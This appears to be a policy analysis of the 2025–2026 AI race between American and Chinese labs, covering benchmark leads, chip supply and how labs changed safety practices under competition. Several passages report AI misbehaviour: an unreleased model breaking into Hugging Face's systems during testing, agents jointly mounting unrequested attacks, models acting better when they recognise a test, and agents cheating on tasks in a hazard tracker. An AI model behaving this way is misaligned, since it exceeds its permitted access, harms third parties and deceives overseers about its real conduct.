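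Other tests rank the two leaders differently. Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 65 points (Voss, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra is second (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). A new version of the same index can also change the result. Many comparisons in September had Claude Fable 5.1 beating GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61, but Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) pointed out that the current version of the index had them tied at 53. Changing the test makes about as much difference as the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

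### How often the lead has changed hands

OpenAI began 2025 with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table combines scores from Epoch AI with release dates to show each time another company took the lead.

| Date | New leader | Model | Time until another lab took the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 days |
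| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 264 days |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 days |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 67 days |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI drew level in about a week |

The lead changed hands seven times in 23 months, always between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs never held it.

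The number of lead changes depends on small differences in score. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Epoch gave it 161 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 160, and ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had taken the top spot. Epoch's later scores put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Using the scores published at the time would add a lead change in June and probably another, back to OpenAI, over the summer.

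OpenAI's two long spells at the top also make its lead look more secure than it was. It stayed ahead by releasing new models, and its rivals were seldom far behind. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored within 0.3 points of each other. Epoch calculates that the typical leading model since early 2024 has held first place for about seven weeks before another model, sometimes from the same company, overtook it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for 352 days, and no model since has led for 100.

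### The national lead: three months or seven

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight (anyone can download and run them), so estimates of how far open models trail closed ones are a fair guide to the US lead over China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another index from Artificial Analysis, designed for comparisons over time, to find the day when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, against 368 for Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so Raschka puts the gap at about three months.

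The 93-day figure grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The 52 days are the best measure of how far behind Moonshot was when it launched the model. The 93 days include time in which Moonshot may have been training a successor.

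In cybersecurity the gap looks about twice as long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes a 16 October report that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The two estimates use different Chinese models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week after Epoch's finding, so some of the difference may be due to timing. They also measure different skills, and Chinese labs may be weaker at hacking than at the mix of tasks in a general index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports this. The institute's tests put two slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025.

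The measured gap may also depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. A lab can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions already on the internet, so general indexes that rely on public benchmarks probably make Chinese labs look closer than they are. In May, the Commerce Department estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, near the top of this range.

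Most of the recent estimates put the national lead at three to seven months. It is closer to three on the general indexes and closer to six in cybersecurity, which matters more to an army or an intelligence agency.

### Which American labs are ahead of China

The national lead is the lead of the best American lab, and the other four may have a much smaller lead or none. The next table uses Epoch's scores as of June 2026, which put all five on the same scale as the best Chinese labs. The last column, calculated from those scores with Raschka's method, gives the number of days from a model's release until another lab reached its score.

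| Lab | Best model | Score | Points behind the leader | Months behind at 14 points a year | Days behind on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 47 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 118 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 182 |
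| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 210 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 148.9 | 12.4 | 10.6 | 253 or more |

The two measures of time can give very different results. Google was 14 days behind when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, but by June its rivals had released better models and Google had not. The differences between labs ranked next to each other are well within Epoch's margin of error, which is several points either way.

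In June, xAI trailed Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, while Meta led the best Chinese model by 1.4 points. By October, Meta had fallen behind too. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Meta's new Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi scored 55 and Muse Wonder 44, though Meta also has a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. The evidence on xAI is weaker because the company has released newer models since April.

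Kimi also briefly passed OpenAI and Google. On 23 October, Willison noted, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on the same index, two points below Kimi. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. For the next 17 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Anthropic was the only US company ahead of Kimi on this index. By early December Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

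Anthropic and OpenAI are now clearly ahead of every Chinese lab, and Google probably is, but Meta and xAI probably are not. For Meta and xAI, a policy that holds China back slows a competitor that has already caught up, rather than protecting a lead.

### A large lead in chips and a small lead in models

The American lead over China is far larger in computing power than in model scores. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, which owns xAI.

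Chinese chip production is even smaller relative to American supply. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that the AI chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have 4 percent of the total computing power of those Nvidia produces. An American lab that received a tenth of Nvidia's output would get two and a half times as much computing power as all of Huawei's customers combined. Google's own chips add to the American total.

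Epoch AI is more pessimistic about Huawei. It calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component every advanced AI chip needs, and gets nearly 3 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. If memory limits both companies' output, Huawei would produce about half a percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028, Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory but get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, so Huawei would still produce only about 1 percent as much.

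Chinese labs have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they also buy some Nvidia chips legally, use smuggled ones and rent capacity abroad. Even so, a tenfold or greater advantage in chips has given the leading American labs a lead of only three to seven months. Epoch's estimates of the computing power used to train particular models partly explain why the lead is so small.

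| Model | Lab | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 380 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 | 149.7 |

Eight and a half months after GPT-5, DeepSeek came within 0.3 points of it with about a seventh of the training compute. Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months, with about an eleventh of the compute. Grok 4 used roughly 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored lower. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but the errors would have to be very large to reverse the pattern.

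A follower needs less compute because training methods improve every month and because of the diffusion Gan describes, which includes distillation. Open weights also help followers, because any lab can study and build on what Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes. In June the best models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek were within 3.5 points of each other. Chip controls do not directly stop any of these advantages for followers, which is why the gap in models is so much smaller than the gap in chips.

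Labs need chips to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models, so a lab short of chips may match a leader's model without being able to offer it to as many people. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that total computing power was therefore the real American advantage, and predicted that Chinese models would likely match American ones during 2025. At the end of that year, however, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was still about eight points behind.

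### What public scores leave out

Benchmarks measure how well finished products do on tests, not how close a lab is to winning a race. A lab with slightly lower scores might be ahead if it had more chips for experiments or had automated more of its own research.

Unreleased models are the largest gap in the evidence. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which is too little time to build a model, so the table of lead changes partly reflects when companies chose to release their models. One American lab could be months ahead of the others without the table showing it. If American labs hold their models back longer than Moonshot does, the true national lead is longer than Raschka's three months.

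Lab executives cannot see inside their competitors either, so public scores may be a better guide to the pressure executives feel than to the true state of the race.

### Which rival is closer to the leader

OpenAI is now Anthropic's closest rival, having matched Anthropic's best model in about a week. The best Chinese model, from Moonshot, is about three months behind. If days of lead stand in for the margin in the extended formula, Moonshot would be the binding rival only if OpenAI minded an Anthropic victory less than about a thirteenth as much as Moonshot did. In the June scores, where Anthropic was 47 days behind OpenAI on release and Alibaba was 182 days behind, the threshold is about a quarter. Executives at the American labs may well feel warmer towards each other than towards China, but meeting either condition would take a great deal of goodwill.

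Late October was an exception. Moonshot was three points behind Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI and Google were five points behind, so Anthropic's nearest rival was a Chinese lab for more than two weeks. A policy that delayed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by a month would have prevented this.

Tighter controls could probably lengthen the national lead, but the evidence gives little reason to expect a dramatic change. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that open models trailed by 9.8 months on the main Artificial Analysis index in December 2024 and by 3.4 months in June 2026, although the controls were in force throughout. The gap might have closed faster without them. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research lengthens its catch-up time only modestly. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's chip shortage to worsen as demand grows, so the controls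 may have more effect in later years.

The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants is four to eight times as long as the lead Raschka estimates. A lead that long would still leave OpenAI about as close to Anthropic as it is today.

Loosening the controls could affect safety more than tightening them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington had approved fewer than one million by the end of May. If a large supply of chips let Moonshot or DeepSeek close the remaining three months, the leading American lab would have a Chinese rival as close as its American one, and probably more hostile. On these measurements, the controls do more for safety by preventing that than by extending a lead over China that already exceeds the gap between the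 top American labs.

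## Observed conduct: what labs did about safety when a rival moved

Public scores put Anthropic and OpenAI much closer to each other than to any Chinese lab, but executives may not worry most about the rival that a benchmark ranks closest. Their actions after a competitor's release are better evidence of which rivals concern them. Economists use a similar method, the event study, to estimate how news affected a company by comparing its share price around the announcement with the price they would have expected without it. For AI safety, the news is a rival's new model, and the outcome is a change in a lab's testing, safeguards or release dates.

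The method is much weaker here than in finance because there are few events to study and nobody publishes a running measure of a lab's caution comparable to a daily share price. Still, most of the changes have dates, and the company or the press gave a reason for many of them.

| Date | Change | Rival or other cause named |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI brings some releases forward | DeepSeek |
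| April 2025 | Google publishes Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report about three weeks after the model | None |
| April 2025 | Newspapers report that OpenAI has cut safety testing to days | Google, Meta and xAI in one account, DeepSeek in another |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards after a rival's release | Any frontier developer |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes Grok 4's safety report about six weeks after the model | None |
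| December 2025 | OpenAI declares a "code red" | Mainly Google |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Unnamed "competitors", weak regulation |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | The model's hacking ability |
| August 2026 | OpenAI slows a release and starts rewriting its safety rules | The model's abilities and a security breach |

A Chinese company appears in only two of the nine rows, and in one of those the attribution is doubtful.

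### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that he would move up some releases in response, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that by the end of the month he also wanted to rethink how much of its technology OpenAI shared. Open weights matter for safety because a lab cannot withdraw them and users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, after Altman postponed them for more safety tests.

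Altman's remarks about bringing releases forward are the best evidence for Anthropic's claim that a close Chinese rival makes American firms hurry. But they concern speed, and a lab can bring a release forward without skipping tests. Fortune reported the remarks in an article about Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI and considered the race a "risky gamble". Adler was worried about AI labs in general, not only Chinese ones.

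DeepSeek also built R1 while the chip controls were in force. If tighter controls had kept DeepSeek a year further behind, OpenAI would probably not have hurried that January, but it would still have scrambled later in response to a Google model.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarized an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* noted that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

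Accounts of the story differ on which rival was responsible. City AM named Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasized open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek. City AM's account is probably more reliable, because TechBriefly is a small technology site and published five days after the original report. Both explanations came from journalists.

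OpenAI's own explanation was automation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper story, says the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests to keep up. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's head of preparedness thought this struck a good balance. Automation may well have made some tests faster without making them worse, but that does not explain why people involved in the testing said it had become less thorough.

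In July 2026, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reported similar complaints from outside testers. Some said they had days instead of weeks to study a model while American labs raced to release new ones. They also blamed the rising computing cost of good tests and labs' limits on their access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, attributed the short testing windows to labs giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. A lab with no close rival might treat outside testers the same way, so not all of the time shortage is evidence of racing.

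### Two code reds

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and took first place on Epoch's index. On 1 December Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" and ordering them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that competition from Anthropic and Meta had also contributed to the alarm, and noted that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

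The order lasted eight weeks. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and online shopping, according to Rogelberg's *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* (2025), and on AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). It released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the extra resources had helped bring the model out sooner, but that it was not a response to Gemini 3.

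Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI had also declared a code red over a Chinese rival, DeepSeek, earlier in 2025, and that he expected one or two code reds a year for a long time. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described code reds in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) as a way of making staff focus on one topic.

These episodes are good evidence that OpenAI reacts to American and Chinese competitors in much the same way, but they show little about safety, because the work OpenAI is known to have postponed was commercial. An eight-week push to ship products could still have put pressure on safety staff, but Rogelberg's account gives no indication that it did.

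### Late safety reports from Google and xAI

When large American labs release a model, they usually publish a report, called a model card or system card, on the tests they ran beforehand and the dangers they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. It called the release experimental and published a short report in mid-April. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticized the omission.

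Neither Google nor xAI blamed a competitor for its late report. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent only 22 days at the top of Epoch's index before OpenAI's o3 replaced it, so Google would have lost nearly all of its time in first place if it had waited three weeks for the report. Google could not have known that in advance, but it knew that American competitors released models every few months. xAI had less to lose by waiting, since Grok 4 never led the index. Both late reports are evidence only of late disclosure, because the labs may have finished their tests on time.

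### OpenAI's rule about rivals

Two labs have clauses about competitors in their safety rules. These clauses are more useful evidence than a chief executive's remarks because they specify in advance which kinds of rival would matter.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. But if "another frontier AI model developer" releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. To do so, it must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

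The clause makes no distinction between countries, but a national lead still has some value for safety under it, because the rival that matters is the closest careless one. The clause would not allow OpenAI to change anything in response to a careful American competitor a week behind it, but it would if a Chinese lab published an open-weight model with the same abilities and OpenAI judged that the other conditions held.

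Suppose OpenAI releases a model with High hacking ability and a Chinese lab publishes an equivalent six months later, which is about the current gap in cybersecurity. OpenAI could then loosen its safeguards. If chip denial stretched the gap to 18 months, the safeguards would stay in place a year longer. That gain would disappear if an American lab released a comparable model with weak safeguards in the meantime. Even without such a release, the gain would be modest, since OpenAI may loosen its rules only once the danger already exists.

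The same revision removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for mass political manipulation, from the dangers the framework covers (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and it did not cite competition.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy tied capability levels to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do, and a list of stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

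In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that had little to do with any particular rival. It wrote that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that no company could meet the highest requirements by itself. On the last point, it cited a RAND finding that protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence services was not yet possible and would probably need government help.

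Other explanations put more weight on competition. Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

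None of these statements names a country, but the timing points to American competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic had released nearly equal models on the same day, 19 days before the change. That is probably too little time to rewrite a policy, so the launch is unlikely to be the only cause, but it shows how close the two companies were. In May Anthropic argued that close competition from Chinese labs would push American firms to skip precautions. It had not mentioned Chinese labs three months earlier, when it made its most important retreat from a safety commitment.

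China may have played an indirect part. Anthropic complained that governments had begun to put AI competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety, and American officials often justify that priority by pointing to China. If so, the race with China helped prevent a common rule, without which Anthropic was unwilling to bind itself. The government channel would then have weakened safety while the United States was already ahead.

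The change was controversial among people who follow AI safety. In a discussion of Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as binding. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that his earlier writing on such commitments had allowed for "escape clauses" if less careful developers neared the frontier. Critics answered that Anthropic had presented its pledge as unconditional. Another commenter pointed to the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make if the company went public, a motive that doesn't depend on having a close competitor.

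### When Anthropic promises to wait

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, commits the company to delay development and deployment if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Highly capable means, roughly, able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or to double the pace of AI progress. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

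This is close to the reasoning of the race models, in which a leader uses its margin to be more cautious. But Anthropic measures its margin against every competitor. With OpenAI about a week behind on public scores, the promise would probably not apply even if chip denial put every Chinese lab two years behind.

In a second promise, Anthropic says that if every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it has done so. A longer US lead over China could affect whether this promise applies. A Chinese lab three months behind might count as about to have such a model, and if it lacked strong safety measures, the promise would not bind Anthropic. A Chinese lab 18 months behind probably would not count, so the promise would depend only on the American labs. It still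 would not apply if one of them had such a model, or soon would, and lacked strong safety measures.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safety measure that works much better than its own and costs no more, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so. Rivalry can therefore raise standards as well as lower them. Within months of the 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, a pattern Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

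These promises are less firm than they sound, because Anthropic decides what counts as "soon" and published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. However, it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the clauses do not cover. Anthropic also wrote that no developer had yet had to stop while less careful ones went ahead, so the new version addresses a problem the company expected but had not yet seen.

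### Caution with a rival close behind

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic reported in its paper on China that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. OpenAI was then level with Anthropic or slightly ahead in the public rankings, so a lab that cared only about leading would have had good reason to sell the model to everyone.

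Anthropic's restricted release shows that a close domestic rival does not always force a lab to release a model publicly. It doesn't show that Anthropic slowed its research, because its staff could keep using the model that customers could not buy. Withholding the model from the public also made it harder for Chinese labs to distil it, and Anthropic may have felt able to wait because it believed no Chinese lab had anything similar. The episode therefore fits the view that a national lead allows caution almost as well as it fits the view that some labs are cautious with or without one.

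OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had said that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed its safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic took first place on Epoch's index. Competition from Anthropic may have shortened the delay, though the dates alone are not proof.

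A security failure also led OpenAI to change course. In July, during safety testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked to the breach and to Astra's abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI took these demanding steps while its closest American rival was about level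 with it.

Labs also have commercial reasons for some caution. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems exposes its maker to lawsuits and frightens off customers, and businesses will not pay for a coding agent that fakes its results. These motives are strongest for failures that customers can see and much weaker for rare catastrophes whose victims would mostly be other people, the kind of harm that labs undercount in Gan's model of competing firms. Labs still pay for some protection against such catastrophes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company's filters against requests for help with biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models.

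### How widely the American labs differ

Two comparisons suggest that US labs behave differently from one another and that the country therefore has no single level of safety. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, published grades from seven outside reviewers, who used 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers relied mostly on public policies and disclosures. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

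| Company | Institute's grade, July 2026 | Model tested by Gray Swan | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | C | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI | Fail | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | C | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The cheating rates measure an outcome, while the grades come closer to measuring effort, though only the effort a company makes public, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. The gap in cheating rates between Google's two models is larger than the gap between OpenAI's and xAI's. Google's smaller and cheaper model may cheat more because it cannot solve as many tasks honestly, or because Google trained it differently.

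These cheating rates do not directly measure whether labs cut corners on safety. A lab could work hard on safety and still produce a model that cheats, since reinforcement learning can reward tricks that pass an automatic check. Some models recognize tests and may behave better in them, a problem Chan described to Axios. Companies also have a commercial reason to stop their agents from cheating, so a low rate may reflect good product development more than concern about catastrophe.

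The United States has only one national lead over China at any time, so that lead cannot explain why one American lab's agent cheats in under 1 percent of runs and another's in half of them. Each lab's own distance from the Chinese labs might explain a little of the difference. In June xAI trailed several Chinese companies on Epoch's index, so it may have felt more pressure from them, but it also ranked last among the five American labs and may have been hurrying to catch up with the others. Its owner's priorities could matter more than either pressure.

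### Safety while the national lead shrank

The US lead over China shrank between December 2024 and June 2026, which allows a crude test of whether a closer China makes American labs less careful. In some ways the labs did become less careful over that period. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to the institute's reviewers, who called this "moving the goalposts".

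Other evidence doesn't fit. People were complaining about rushed tests at OpenAI by April 2025, early in the period, and OpenAI introduced its strictest new measures in August and September 2026, when the lead was about the shortest it had been. Over the same 18 months, the American labs also competed harder with each other, their models became more dangerous, and the federal government showed little interest in regulating safety. Any of these could have changed the labs' policies, and there are too few events on the public record to separate their effects.

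The record also overrepresents what labs chose to announce or could not hide. The best account of OpenAI's shortened testing came from anonymous sources, and other labs may have made similar cuts that nobody leaked. The reasons labs give are not fully reliable either, because a lab that wants tighter chip controls benefits from blaming China, and one that has broken a promise can excuse itself by blaming "competitors" in general.

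The most useful natural experiment so far is the 17 days in the autumn of 2026 when Moonshot was Anthropic's nearest rival. If Anthropic shortened its tests of Claude Fable 5.2 because of Moonshot's model, that would be direct evidence that a longer national lead would have made the release somewhat safer. Checking this would require Anthropic's release schedule from before Moonshot's launch and any internal discussion of OpenAI's next model, which was also close to release.

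## Statements and cases: the 2026 attempts to slow American labs together

In 2026 an unusual number of insiders described what sets a lab's release schedule, which outsiders cannot see. More than a thousand employees asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, because no lab could slow down alone. Several chief executives later said the industry needed to pace itself. Within about nine weeks, OpenAI had twice paused part of its work, and leaders of all five American labs had signed a safety agreement with President Trump.

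### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed. A few days later Willison counted 1,324 names, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The signers believe AI may soon automate AI research. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

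The signers said no lab could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They asked for an international solution, which they would hardly need if only the American labs mattered, though the quoted phrase could refer to pressure from any other lab, American or Chinese. One of the signers, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

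The day after the letter came out, Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, and that pacing was "in everyone's interest" as models became more capable. He later said on a podcast that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities. He also said that OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording, so the letter is not fully independent evidence of what employees think. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

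### Amodei on commerce and China

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down now. Since the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if labs used it for safety research.

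His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei warned that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

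Amodei blames "commercial incentives" for the race to the bottom on safety. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), he also thinks that a perceived need to keep ahead of China limits how far democracies can pace themselves, and that the stronger kinds of global agreement are unlikely. On this account, competition between companies makes the labs hurry, and the race with China limits how much they could slow down even if they all agreed to. A longer national lead would relax that limit but would not reduce the commercial pressure. In May, by contrast, Anthropic had named close competition from Chinese labs as a source of pressure on private firms.

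The word "perceived" matters because adding six months to the lead gives no extra time for safety if officials think any loss of lead is intolerable. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a critical newsletter, asks which capabilities the United States has to lead in, by how much and for how long. Until someone answers that, nobody can calculate how much pacing is possible. A government content with a two-month lead could give up most of an eight-month one.

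Other lab leaders welcomed the essay within hours, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Altman promised to give evaluators the same access, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, liked the direction but thought the details needed work.

According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech 2026), Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China. On 14 September he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Both the White House and the labs knew at the time that American models were months ahead. His response is some of the clearest evidence about the government channel, and it counts against the hope that a lead of that size makes Washington readier to act. No one knows whether a two-year lead would have changed his mind.

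### What the speakers had to gain

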